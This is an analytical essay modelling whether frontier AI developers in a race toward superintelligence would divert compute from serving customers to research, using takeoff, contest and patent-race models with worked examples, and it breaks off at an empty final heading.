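# Would AI developers in a race move computing power from products to training?

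## What a developer does with its compute, and what would count as diversion

A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability. Its main input is compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity it owns or rents. It uses the same stock of compute to run its finished models for customers and to build the models that will replace them. Customers currently want more than the leading developers can supply, so a chip used to build the next model is usually one that a customer would have paid to use.

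Suppose such a company comes to believe that a rival is close to superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses the best human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The company could carry on as before, or it could move chips from its products to research, hoping to get there first or at least not far behind. The second choice is *diversion*, which means moving compute from customers to research because of a belief about a rival, so that customers get less than they otherwise would.

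The belief could matter a great deal because AI models can do AI research. As models improve, they speed up the work that produces the next model. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) bases its account of the final stretch of AI development on this feedback. A company that falls behind at that stage might never catch up. Anthropic appears to plan on something like this. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the prospectus for the company's stock market listing and interpreted its core business plan as recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. On his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

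Leads may compound less than this suggests. In *Leaderbored*, the newsletter writer benn points out that the company with the best model attracts the most customers and uses up its chips serving them, while a less popular rival has chips free to build something better. But the leader gives up its advantage this way only if it chooses to sell, and diversion would mean choosing to sell less.

### The uses of compute

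*Inference* means running a trained model. Paying customers use the model through subscriptions or by connecting their own software to it, and free users share the same chips. OpenAI alone serves around a billion people, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much compute the largest developers use. Free users count as customers for the purposes of diversion. The developer's own staff also run the models. Using one to answer routine email is ordinary internal use, but using it to design and run AI experiments counts as research.

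Research compute is the computing power used to build better models. Most of it goes to work done before the final training run, which produces the released model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, include in this earlier work experiments at various scales, synthetic data, and models that the company never releases. They estimate that final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024. So a developer in a hurry could use extra chips to test more ideas at once, even if it had no giant training run ready to start.

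Safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm, also needs chips. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a developer that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research. Here, "research" on its own means capability research. Gan acknowledges that the line between safety and capability research is blurry, because legitimate safety work can also make models more capable.

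Many chips can move between these uses. Gan quotes Anthropic as telling investors that it allocates "a single, fungible pool" of compute among research, model development, customers and internal use, and that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chips can switch uses partly because some research consists largely of inference, which the chips that serve customers already run. This includes reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the scores.

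Engineers at the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote, in Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, that all the servers running its V3 and R1 models served users during the daytime peak, and that some switched to research and training each night, when demand was lower. Microsoft plans for similar flexibility at a much larger scale. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that the company would use its linked sites for a large training job, then for generating data, then for inference. In CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, Nadella calls the result "a very fungible fleet". Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic spent years on software that places each job on whichever suitable chip is available, across several makes of chip and several cloud companies.

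Not all of a developer's compute can move from products to training. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to other developers' models from their own data centres, and a developer may be unable to reassign those machines to research. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts this partner-run capacity at roughly a tenth of Anthropic's compute in 2025, and at up to a quarter of the size of OpenAI's own fleet. Compute may also be poorly suited to a new use. Anthropic warned investors that it might hold such infrastructure if its needs changed, and Gan gives the example of compute built for training once training ends. benn makes roughly this point in denying that a company has a single knob with building at one end and selling at the other. Still, the movable part looks large, and DeepSeek's routine suggests that some of it can move within hours.

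### Three tests for diversion

A shift of compute is diversion when three conditions all hold: research gains compute, customers get less than they otherwise would, and a belief about a rival causes the shift. DeepSeek's nightly switch, for instance, gives research more chips but doesn't meet the second condition, because it happens while most users are asleep.

Compute counts as diverted only if customers get less than the developer would have given them had it not come to believe what it did about its rival. When demand exceeds supply, customers always get less than they would buy, and any research uses some compute they would have bought. If that counted as diversion, every developer would be diverting compute all the time. The developer's earlier budgets and product plans are the natural place to look for what it would have given customers.

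The cause is harder to establish than the other two. It depends on what the decision-makers believed about a rival at the time, which outsiders seldom learn. Checking afterwards how close the rival really was doesn't help, because a mistaken belief can also lead a company to move chips. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a set of proposals for what AI companies could record and report, counts dividing compute among teams as a high-stakes decision, alongside launching a training run. It rates information about how companies make such decisions as highly sensitive because it would expose their strategy. Ordinary competition makes the cause harder still to interpret. A company that pulls chips from its products because a rival has released a better chatbot meets all three tests, yet it may only be trying to win back subscribers. Such a case is some evidence about what the company would do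 if it thought superintelligence was near, but it is weaker than it looks, because a company trying to win back subscribers has a reason to return the chips to customers soon.

Several common events resemble diversion.

A developer can expand its research without taking computing power from customers by buying or renting more chips, even from a competitor. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that its rival xAI had been using, and part of Colossus 2 (Epoch AI, *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, 2026). SpaceX, which now owns xAI, gave the price as $1.25 billion a month in its prospectus (quoted in Willison, 2026). The capacity began to arrive in May, the month of the agreement, but getting it that quickly depended on a competitor having chips to spare. Anthropic gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before the chips go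 into use, so a developer alarmed by this month's news would mostly have to work with the chips it already has or has ordered.

Closing an unprofitable product also frees chips, which may well go to research. If the company would have closed the product anyway, the rival didn't cause the shift.

Rationing under scarcity is the easiest to mistake for diversion, because it affects customers in the same way. Anthropic's usage limits frustrated many of its customers, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI*. But a developer will impose limits whenever demand grows faster than its computing capacity, even if research gets no additional compute. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, described this kind of shortage, according to CRN, saying that the company had been short of infrastructure for many quarters and that demand was still rising in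 many places at once. A new limit suggests diversion only if research compute rose at the same time and by more than the company had planned.

A developer may also make customers wait for a new model while it reduces the model's own risks. The chips that would have served the new model may then go to testing or to customers of older models.

### Why a growing fleet hides diversion

A developer can also buy compute and divert it at the same time, which makes the diversion hard to see. Of every 100 units of compute in Gan's reference case, 50 go to capability research, 5 to safety research and 45 to customers, and the fleet doubles every six months. Gan assumed these numbers for illustration, though Anthropic's spending on compute did double about that fast between mid-2025 and mid-2026. A developer that started with 100 units and let its fleet double, but held customers at 45 units, would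 be both buying and diverting.

| | Whole fleet | Customers | All other uses | Customers' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 100 | 45 | 55 | 45% |
| In six months, shares unchanged | 200 | 90 | 110 | 45% |
| In six months, customers held at 45 | 200 | 45 | 155 | 22.5% |

Customers still have 45 units of compute, and none has lost any existing service. But the other uses have nearly tripled, from 55 units to 155, and customers have half of what they would have had if the developer had kept dividing its compute in the same proportions. Comparing only customers' compute before and after would miss this change.

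Gan counts losses in this second way, as the shortfall from the services that customers would have received on the reference path. Gan assumes that value rises with the square root of compute, so the first units matter most and the loss in value is smaller than the loss in compute. Customers who received 45 units instead of 90 would get about 29 percent less value from the same model. Gan asks a different question, whether customers or capability research should give up compute for safety, and none of the policies in the paper raises capability research above its usual share. The same method of counting still applies when a developer moves compute from products to training.

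The figure of 90 units is only a guess about what customers would otherwise have received. If demand would have grown to just 60 units, customers are 15 short, and the remaining chips would have gone elsewhere anyway. If demand would have stayed at 45, they have lost nothing, even though their share has halved. Diversion can also happen while customers receive more computing power. A developer that raised their allocation from 45 units to 70, when it would otherwise have given them 90, could announce record capacity for its products while diverting 20 units to research.

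Research's share of compute can also mislead, because it can fall while the amount of research compute grows. OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024. But Epoch AI estimates that the company's total computing power quadrupled in 2025. Even if research had used all of OpenAI's compute in 2024, half of the 2025 total would be about twice as much.

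Better models complicate the count further, because they can do more for a customer with the same chip. Gan assumes a tenfold gain in quality over the period in which AI comes to surpass the top experts. Customers held at 45 units might therefore see their service improve every month, and a developer could argue that the diverted chips improved it. That might be right in the long run, but in the meantime customers would be getting less than the company could have given them with the models it already had.

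### Ways to divert, from mild to severe

In the mildest form of diversion, as in the example, the developer lets its products grow more slowly than they otherwise would have. It puts off a feature that needs a lot of compute, or turns down a large new contract, and sends the incoming chips to research. Existing customers notice little, so this is the form outsiders are least likely to detect. A developer whose fleet of chips doubles every six months could free a great deal of compute this way without cutting any existing customer's service.

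Usage limits go further, since people who already rely on a product can do less with it. The developer can start with free users, who bring in no subscription revenue, and tighten the limits on paying customers later. Higher prices also free up chips by reducing demand, but the customers who stay pay more, so a developer that needs revenue to pay for its compute might well prefer raising prices to limiting usage.

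Closing a product frees all its chips at once. It also sends the product's users to competitors, possibly including the rival that caused the alarm, and those users may not return.

In the most extreme case, the developer finishes a new model and does not release it. Keeping a finished model from general release is called *withholding*, and companies may do it for safety or other reasons. In a race, a developer might also withhold a model so that its own researchers could use it to speed up their work while rivals could not study it or train on its answers. Withholding does not necessarily reduce the compute that serves customers. Older models can keep running on the compute they already use, and the developer saves the extra compute that a launch would have needed.

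## Models of research: how much time extra compute would save

A developer has reason to divert compute from products only if the extra research would bring superintelligence noticeably closer. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is mostly about the commercial prize and how rivals respond to one another, but it builds on a model of a single developer's research. The model gives an arrival date for superintelligence for any share of its compute that the developer uses for research.

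The model covers the *takeoff period*, which runs from when AI can automate machine learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every domain (roughly superintelligence). Gan takes the length of this period, 18 months for a developer at full speed, from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### How the model works

Gan measures capability on a scale that runs from 0 at the start of the takeoff period to 1 at the end. A developer climbs the scale at this pace:

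pace = φ × (xK)^ε

K is the developer's total compute, which doubles every six months, and x is the share that goes to research. The exponent ε is the *research elasticity*, the percentage by which research speeds up when research compute rises by one percent. Gan sets it at 0.5, so a developer has to quadruple its research compute to double its research speed. The factor φ measures how much the developer's own models help its researchers, and it rises tenfold over the period. Progress accelerates because K and φ both grow. At full speed, the first half of the scale takes about 15 months and the second half about three.

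However a developer divides its compute, it has to get through the same total amount of research to reach the top. A larger research share gets it there sooner. Setting the total at a new share equal to the total at the usual share gives the arrival formula:

e^(γT) = 1 + (x₀/x)^ε × (e^(γT₀) − 1)

- T is the length of the takeoff period, in months, at the new research share x.
- T₀ is its length at the usual research share x₀. Gan uses 18 months and 50 percent.
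- ε is the research elasticity, 0.5.
- γ is the monthly growth rate of research capacity, which is ε times the growth rate of compute. Compute that doubles every six months grows at ln 2/6 a month, so γ is ln 2/12, and research capacity doubles once a year.
- e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.

The factor φ no longer appears. A model of a given capability helps its developer equally whatever the research share, so self-improvement affects the answer only through T₀.

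### What the formula gives

Suppose a developer raises its research share from the usual 50 percent to 75 percent at the start of the period. With T₀ at 18 months, e^(γT₀) is 2^1.5, or about 2.83. The ratio (0.5/0.75)^0.5 is about 0.82, so the right-hand side is 1 + 0.82 × 1.83, or about 2.49. Solving for T gives about 15.8 months.

If the developer moves all of the customers' 45 percent to research and keeps the 5 percent for safety research, the research share rises to 95 percent and the takeoff period lasts about 14.6 months. Cutting customers off for the whole period therefore saves about 3.4 months. These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts.

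The saving is modest partly because the switch multiplies research compute by only 1.9, which ordinary growth would do in under six months. With an elasticity of 0.5, this makes research about 38 percent faster. A developer that finishes early also misses the largest chip deliveries, which come last. If compute did not grow and the period still took 18 months with the usual share of compute going to research, the switch would shorten it to about 13.1 months.

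A developer might not become alarmed until well into the period. In his paper on safety research, Gan extends the formula to shares that change midway by adding up the research done before and after the change. A developer that moved to 95 percent at month 12 would finish at about month 16.5, saving about 1.5 months. One that waited until month 15 would save about three weeks. By month 12, the developer has already done more than half of the research needed for the full rise in capability, though it has covered less than a third of the capability scale.

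A few months may still matter a great deal, because capability rises so steeply near the end. The developer that switched at the start finishes at 14.6 months, when an otherwise identical developer at the usual share has covered only about 46 percent of the scale. This comparison depends on φ. If self-improvement is weaker than Gan assumes, the gap in months stays the same for a given T₀, but the gap in capability when the first developer finishes is smaller.

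The saving also depends on the other inputs. Each row in the table below changes one input and keeps the rest the same, with γ recalculated where needed. In every row except the last, the developer moves to a 95 percent research share at the start.

| Case | Months at the usual share | Months after the switch | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gan's baseline | 18 | 14.6 | 3.4 |
| Research elasticity of 1 | 18 | 13.4 | 4.6 |
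| Research elasticity of 0.3 | 18 | 15.6 | 2.4 |
| Compute doubles once a year | 18 | 13.9 | 4.1 |
| Shorter takeoff period | 9 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| Longer takeoff period | 36 | 31.2 | 4.8 |
| Research already had 70 percent | 18 | 16.3 | 1.7 |
| Only half the customers' compute can move | 18 | 16.0 | 2.0 |

The time saved is between about two and five months in all of these cases. Moving half of the customers' compute saves well over half as much time as moving all of it, so the first chips a developer moved would save the most time.

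The growth rate of compute is one of the less certain inputs. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that growth will slow as each new project takes longer to plan and build. If new chips arrive more slowly, moving existing chips from products to training would save more time. But slower growth would probably also lengthen the takeoff period. In the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can complete. Diverting chips from products can't make up for a lasting slowdown of that kind, because a developer can divert the same chips only once.

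### How strongly research responds to compute

Gan does not estimate the research elasticity. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which uses the same model, lists both the elasticity of 0.5 and the tenfold self-improvement as illustrative.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggest an indirect way to estimate how much extra compute increases research effort. If a company spends its research budget as efficiently as it can, an input's share of the budget equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by one percent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. If compute accounted for all the rest, one percent more compute would raise research effort by about 0.67 percent.

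Research teams working in parallel partly repeat one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) represents this duplication with a second elasticity, λ. When λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. A λ of 0.75, for example, would reduce 0.67 to Gan's 0.5. Gan's value is therefore plausible, but getting to it from any measurement takes a good deal of guesswork.

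Cunningham and colleagues point out that even when a company spends inefficiently, its budget shares reflect what its managers believe each input is worth. A decision to divert compute would rest on the same beliefs, even if they are wrong, so budget shares could still help predict it. They also propose asking research managers directly how much more progress they would make with twice the compute, twice the researchers, or both. The answers about compute would approximate the number that Gan's formula requires.

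The elasticity may also rise during the takeoff period, though Gan holds it constant. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, count AI researchers as labour and assume their number grows with the compute available to run them. While humans do much of the research, doubling compute does not add human researchers. Once AI does nearly all of it, doubling research compute doubles both the researchers and the experiments they can run. Only duplicated work then limits the gain, so the elasticity would approach λ. With an elasticity of 1 throughout, the switch at month 12 would save about 2.3 months instead of 1.5.

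The self-improvement in the model is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues asked whether better models already speed up research enough for progress to keep accelerating with no growth in staff or compute. They calculated that this would require each one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index to make research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimated the actual gain since early 2025 at 9 percent per point, based on Anthropic engineers' own reports of a fourfold speed-up. Cunningham and colleagues considered those reports very likely too high, but they also thought the gain per point was increasing. In Gan's model, weaker self-improvement would lengthen the takeoff period, and diverting compute from products would save more months but a smaller fraction of that period.

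### Staff, data and experiment time

Extra chips help research most when it is short of compute, and several models suggest that it will be. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), further progress in automating coding matters less and less because the developer runs short of compute for experiments. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how slower does takeoff go with 10 less compute*, uses a similar model to study a tenfold cut in compute. In that model, progress depends almost entirely on compute for experiments. Sceptics of an intelligence explosion often cite this shortage as a reason why AI researchers alone could not speed up progress very far. The shortage would also give a developer a reason to move chips from serving customers to research.

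The data leave it unclear how severe the shortage would be. Whitfill and Wu used figures for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. A value above 1 means that one can largely replace the other, and a value near 0 means that each is of little use without more of the other. Their estimate was 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but about zero when they counted only how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. They warned that this assumption could make the second result badly wrong.

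Under the second way of counting, if a developer uses diverted chips to train a larger next model as well as to run experiments, each full-size experiment needs more compute. A developer that doubles the compute for both can run no more full-size experiments than before.

Moving computing power from products to training is less useful when a developer is also short of other things, such as judgement about which experiments to run and what to learn from them. The AI Futures update calls this judgement research taste. More chips would let a team test more ideas, but some of the extra ideas would be bad. The update's takeoff period begins when coding is automated but AI's research taste is still below that of the best humans.

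Data can also run short. The AI Futures update assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms, and one of its forecasters, Eli, lengthened his timelines partly because that assumption might be wrong. Extra chips could ease a shortage by generating synthetic data, but only where it is good enough to train on.

Extra chips let a developer run more experiments side by side, but an experiment that depends on the result of the last one still has to wait for it. Researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* expected the time that experiments take to limit progress even if AI labour were abundant. They guessed that progress might still be between 2 and 20 times faster, partly because AI could design better experiments and stop failing ones early. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) assumes that a new training run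 takes three months. Gan's formula leaves out this delay because it treats progress as continuous. A three-month run could easily determine whether a developer that switches at month 12, hoping to save 1.5 months, saves any time at all.

### Turning customers' chips into researchers

Gan's model also treats every unit of research compute as equally useful, but some of the chips that serve customers would be of little use for training a frontier model. A large training run needs thousands of chips working in step over fast connections, whereas a company can serve customers from smaller groups of chips in scattered data centres.

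AI research agents, models that write code and run experiments with little supervision, make this less of an obstacle because the chips that serve customers can also run them. Developers have already begun to use compute this way. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference" had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted by Cunningham and colleagues). OpenAI did not give the starting share, which may have been tiny, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much any developer spends on inference for research. In April 2026 Epoch AI judged that running more AI agents gave a research advantage that was perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing, and it expected that to change within a few years.

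Agents can't fully replace training compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss evidence that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in large training runs. A developer with many more agents but no more training compute could find better methods but be unable to use them fully. Chips that now serve customers would probably be most useful for running agents and small experiments, which would free the chips already used for research to do large runs. How much of Gan's 3.4 months a developer could gain depends on how well that swap works.

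### Training and inference without a race

*GATE* (2025), an economic model from Epoch AI, also divides compute between training and inference, but for the whole economy. Training compute increases the range of tasks that AI can do, and inference compute increases the number of "digital workers" available for each of those tasks. Too little of either limits how much work AI does, because the digital workers can do few tasks or there are too few of them.

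In GATE, an imaginary social planner chooses the split to maximise the value of consumption over time. The planner has no rival, so the model cannot show whether fear of one would change the split. GATE does include a cost that Gan's formula omits, because AI's work adds to economic output and part of that output pays for more AI. In Gan's formula, compute keeps doubling even if the developer stops serving customers. A developer that needed customers' money to buy chips would save less time than the formula suggests, particularly if it diverted compute for a long time.

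Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* argues that developers should use roughly equal amounts of compute for training and inference. A developer can often get equally good answers from a model that takes more compute to train and less to run, for instance by training a smaller model on more data. As a rule of thumb, using ten times as much training compute cuts inference compute by about nine tenths. A developer that uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference could therefore offer the same quality with 10 units of each, reducing its total from 101 units to 20.

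The result changes only gradually if the exchange is less even. If multiplying training compute by 10^β lets a developer divide inference compute by 10^α, total compute is lowest when training gets a share of α/(α + β). For example, if ten times as much training compute cut inference compute by 99 percent, α would be 2 and β would be 1, and training would get two thirds. The argument assumes that developers can still trade training compute for inference compute, and Epoch AI notes that they may run out of ways to do so.

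This argument is about providing a fixed quality of service with the least compute, whereas a developer that diverts compute accepts worse service in order to finish sooner. How evenly a developer splits its compute therefore doesn't show whether it is racing. A developer in a hurry could still use the exchange by first training a model that needs less compute to run. It could later move chips from customers to research without making the service any worse, though it would have to spend the training compute before it got any chips back.

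## Models of racing: how a rival's position changes the incentive

Reaching superintelligence a few months sooner is worth most to a developer if it changes who gets there first. The *prize* is the difference in value between arriving first and arriving later. A developer that diverts compute raises its chance of winning the prize. In exchange it gives up the profit its customers would have brought in, along with other benefits such as their loyalty and the data from their use. Diversion pays when

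gain in the chance of winning × prize > profit and other benefits lost

The profit a developer could lose by moving computing power from products to training is what customers pay above the cost of serving them. A company can earn a lot of this profit and still lose money overall. Epoch AI wrote in April 2026 that research costs were the main reason AI companies were not yet profitable, and a developer has those costs whether or not it moves computing power to training.

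A rival's position matters mainly because it affects how much a developer can improve its chance of winning by moving computing power to training. A gain of a few months might decide a close race but make no difference when one developer is far ahead.

### Gan's model of a race

Gan starts from the research formula that gives the 3.4-month saving and adds competitors. Each developer picks one research share and keeps it for the whole takeoff period. Safety research stays at 5 percent of compute, and customers get the rest. A developer's expected payoff is

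payoff = S × e^(−rT) × (Πp + B)

- S is the probability that the industry gets through the takeoff period without a catastrophe, which would wipe out every developer's payoff. In the baseline, faster research by any developer lowers it.
- T is the developer's own arrival date, in months, and r is the discount rate, which Gan sets at 0.25 percent a month.
- Π is the value of winning commercial leadership, and p is the developer's chance of winning it.
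- B is the value the developer keeps whether or not it wins.

The chance of winning depends on how the arrival dates compare:

p = e^(−κT) ÷ (the sum of e^(−κT) over all the developers)

Economists call this a logit contest. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a given rival by e^κ, where κ is the *contest sensitivity*. If κ is zero, the winner is drawn at random, regardless of arrival dates. If κ is very large, the first developer to arrive almost always wins.

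To find the share each developer would choose, Gan works out what one more month of delay would do to it. The developer would collect its payoff later, which costs r. Its rivals would also take some of its chance at the prize, which costs κ(N−1)π/N, where N is the number of developers and π is the prize's share of everything the industry has at stake. In return, a catastrophe would become less likely. Gan measures this by the cumulative hazard, which is the monthly risk of catastrophe added up over the period. V is the amount by which it would fall, per month of delay, if all the developers slowed down together. A developer that slows down alone gets only V/N. Each developer settles where the benefit of delay equals its cost, which gives the racing condition:

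V = Nr + κ(N−1)π

The baseline has three developers, with κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. The right-hand side is then about 8.3 percent a month, of which 7.5 percentage points come from the contest. A racing developer therefore accepts another month of delay only if it would reduce the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. If the developers could agree on a common share, one of them would win the prize whatever share they chose, and they would accept a month of delay for a reduction of 0.0025.

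With these numbers, each developer puts 11 percent of its compute into research when there are two developers, 50 percent when there are three, and 95 percent, which is everything except the safety share, when there are four or five. The takeoff period lasts about 28 months with two developers, 18 with three and 14.6 with four or five.

Gan assumed the 50 percent share and then chose the κ that would produce it, so it is not a result of the model. The other shares depend heavily on that choice. Halving κ lowers the share for three developers from 50 percent to 8 percent, and doubling it raises the share to 95 percent.

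Gan also leaves customer revenue out of the payoff, so a developer in the model loses nothing by taking chips away from customers. Only the fear of catastrophe holds it back, and the baseline puts the chance of catastrophe at full speed at 75 percent. If that chance were below about 12 percent, developers would put more than half their chips into research even if arriving first won them nothing. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the risk at 5 to 10 percent. A developer that shared this view and still gave customers half its chips would need another reason to do so, and revenue is the obvious one. The 95 percent figure is therefore poor evidence that developers in a crowded race would abandon their customers.

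The contest model in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) subtracts the price of each unit of compute from the developer's payoff. For a developer that already has its chips, the price of using one for research is the profit the chip would have earned from a customer. Strong customer demand would then have the same effect as a high price, making racing less attractive.

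### The contest with customer revenue added

A worked example, not meant as a forecast, shows how much the lost profit matters. Two developers are level, and each would finish the takeoff period in 18 months. One moves all the compute it uses to serve customers into research at the start and finishes 3.4 months sooner, while the other carries on as before.

At Gan's κ of 0.075, a lead of 3.4 months multiplies the developer's odds of winning by e^0.255, or about 1.29, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to about 56 percent. For that gain of 6.3 percentage points to be worthwhile, the prize must exceed about 16 times the profit lost. The developer goes without that profit for 14.6 months, so the prize must exceed about 19 years of profit at the same rate.

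A lead could matter much more than this. If κ were 0.5, a value chosen here for comparison and not taken from Gan, each month of lead would multiply the odds of winning by about 1.65. The same 3.4 months would then raise the chance of winning to about 85 percent, and a prize of 3 times the lost profit would be enough to justify moving computing power to training.

The gain also depends on where the two developers start. In each row of the table, the developer saves 3.4 months and its rival does not respond. "Prize needed" is a multiple of the profit lost.

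| Starting position | Gain at κ = 0.075 | Prize needed | Gain at κ = 0.5 | Prize needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 6.3 points | 16 times | 35 points | 3 times |
| Rival 6 months ahead | 6.2 points | 16 times | 17 points | 6 times |
| Rival 12 months ahead | 5.5 points | 18 times | 1.1 points | 92 times |
| Rival 12 months behind | 4.9 points | 20 times | 0.2 points | 500 times |

The rival's position hardly matters when κ is low. At high κ, a developer a year behind would gain almost nothing by moving computing power from products to training, because it would still finish more than eight months after its rival. The gain is largest when a developer is slightly behind and the move would put it slightly ahead. With a rival 1.7 months in front and a κ of 0.5, for example, the move would raise the developer's chance of winning from 30 to 70 percent.

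If both developers divert the same amount of computing power to training, neither gains ground and both lose their profit. Suppose κ is 0.5, the prize is worth 10 and each developer's profit is worth 1. If neither diverts, each can expect half the prize plus its profit, or 6. If both divert, each can expect 5. If only one diverts, it can expect about 8.5 and its rival about 2.5. Each does better by diverting whatever the other does, so both end up with 5 instead of 6. They would avoid this only if they had an agreement that each trusted the other to keep, or if the prize were less than about 3 times the profit.

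A developer can move only some of the chips that serve its customers. Moving half of them saves about 2 months, which at a κ of 0.5 raises the chance of winning by 23 points. Moving the other half adds only 11 more. If profit falls in proportion to compute, the first half is worth moving when the prize exceeds about 2.2 times the total profit, and the second half when it exceeds about 4.4 times. Between those values the developer would do best to keep some customers, so partial diversion seems more likely than a complete shutdown.

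The calculation also assumes that superintelligence is achievable. A developer that saw only a 10 percent chance of this would need a prize ten times as large, which is about 29 times the lost profit if κ is 0.5 and about 160 times if κ is 0.075.

Diverting computing power to research may not be worthwhile when the race is dangerous, because nobody collects the prize after a catastrophe. In Gan's baseline, two developers who are level and at full speed have only a 25 percent chance of avoiding one. Gan's hazard figures imply that this chance would fall to about 21.5 percent if one of them moved to a 95 percent research share. With a κ of 0.075, that developer's chance of both surviving and winning would fall from 12.5 to 12.1 percent, so diversion would not be worthwhile even if customers brought in no profit. With a κ of 0.5, the developer's chance would rise to about 18 percent. If the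 baseline chance of catastrophe were 25 percent instead of 75, it would rise at both values of κ. Two developers with the same prospects could therefore make opposite choices because their managers disagree about the danger.

### Leaders, followers and giving up

In the table, the rival never responds. Since the early 1980s, economists have studied races in which rivals do respond to each other, mostly with patents in mind. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) examines when a race stays competitive and when all but one firm drop out.

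The first model has two firms whose chance of making a discovery grows with the time they have spent on research. One firm starts slightly earlier. The prize is large enough to make research worthwhile for one firm but not for two, and neither can speed up. If both keep going, the early starter will be the first to reach the point where staying in is profitable whatever the other does. The late starter can foresee that it will have to quit then, so it quits at once. Even a tiny head start is enough to cause this, although the late starter had nearly as good a chance of making the discovery first, because it could never become the more likely winner.

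The result changes if the firm behind can jump ahead. Fudenberg and colleagues allowed for this by splitting the research into two stages, so that a lucky follower could finish the first stage before the leader. They also modelled a race in which each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. Each period, a firm can take no steps, one step, or two steps at more than double the cost of one. Firms that are level both take two steps as the finish approaches. A firm two or more steps behind drops out, and the leader then slows to one step per period.

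A firm one step behind chases some of the time and gives up the rest. Suppose the patent is worth 100, a double step costs 20 and the leader has two steps to go. If the leader takes one step while the follower takes two, they draw level, and each can then expect to make 30. If the leader also takes two steps, it wins and the follower loses the 20 it spent. The leader therefore varies its choice, taking a single step two thirds of the time and a double step otherwise. The follower's expected gain from chasing is then two thirds of 30, which equals the cost of its double step, so it does equally well on average whether it chases or gives up.

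In later models, this pattern is smoother. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, found that the leader makes more effort than the follower and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, found the same in a two-stage race, where both firms increase their research if the follower catches up. The *discouragement effect* is economists' term for the tendency of a competitor that is far behind to reduce its effort.

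People in laboratory races follow this pattern only loosely. In an experiment by Kassab and Xie (2025), players who were level put in the most effort and followers put in the least. But in *Racing with uncertainty*, an earlier test of the Harris and Vickers model, leaders did not invest more than followers who were only moderately behind.

An AI developer that gave up the race would keep its chips on products, where they earn money. The discouragement effect therefore works against moving chips to training just when a rival's progress might prompt the move, because a rival that is close to superintelligence may also be far ahead. A developer that thought it was a month or two behind would have a strong reason to move chips to training, but one that thought it was a year behind in a decisive contest would have a strong reason to keep selling its products.

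The leader's incentive is less clear. In the logit example, a developer a year ahead gains less from diverting compute than a developer a year behind. But the example leaves out the possibility that the leader could drive its rival out of the race. In the patent model with delayed information, a firm that gets two steps ahead no longer has to hurry. Similarly, *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race* (Harris and Vickers, 1985) found that competition affects the winner's behaviour only in the first stage, if at all. A leading AI developer might therefore divert compute for a short time to open a gap, then return the chips to serving customers. This would work only if the rival could see the gap and thought it too wide to close.

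AI research seems closer to the races that allow jumping ahead, because a new training method could put a follower in front, as a lucky first stage does in the patent model. A follower may also be less afraid of a catastrophe, because it has less to lose. Gan's model shows this effect. When two developers are level, a small increase in one's research always gives the other a reason to do more, because the other is now less likely to win the prize and so has less to protect by being careful. With three developers and Gan's baseline numbers, the effects of the smaller stake and the smaller chance of winning cancel out exactly, so a small change by one doesn't change what the others do. Larger changes do affect them. If one of the three almost stops its research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 percent.

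### What developers know about each other

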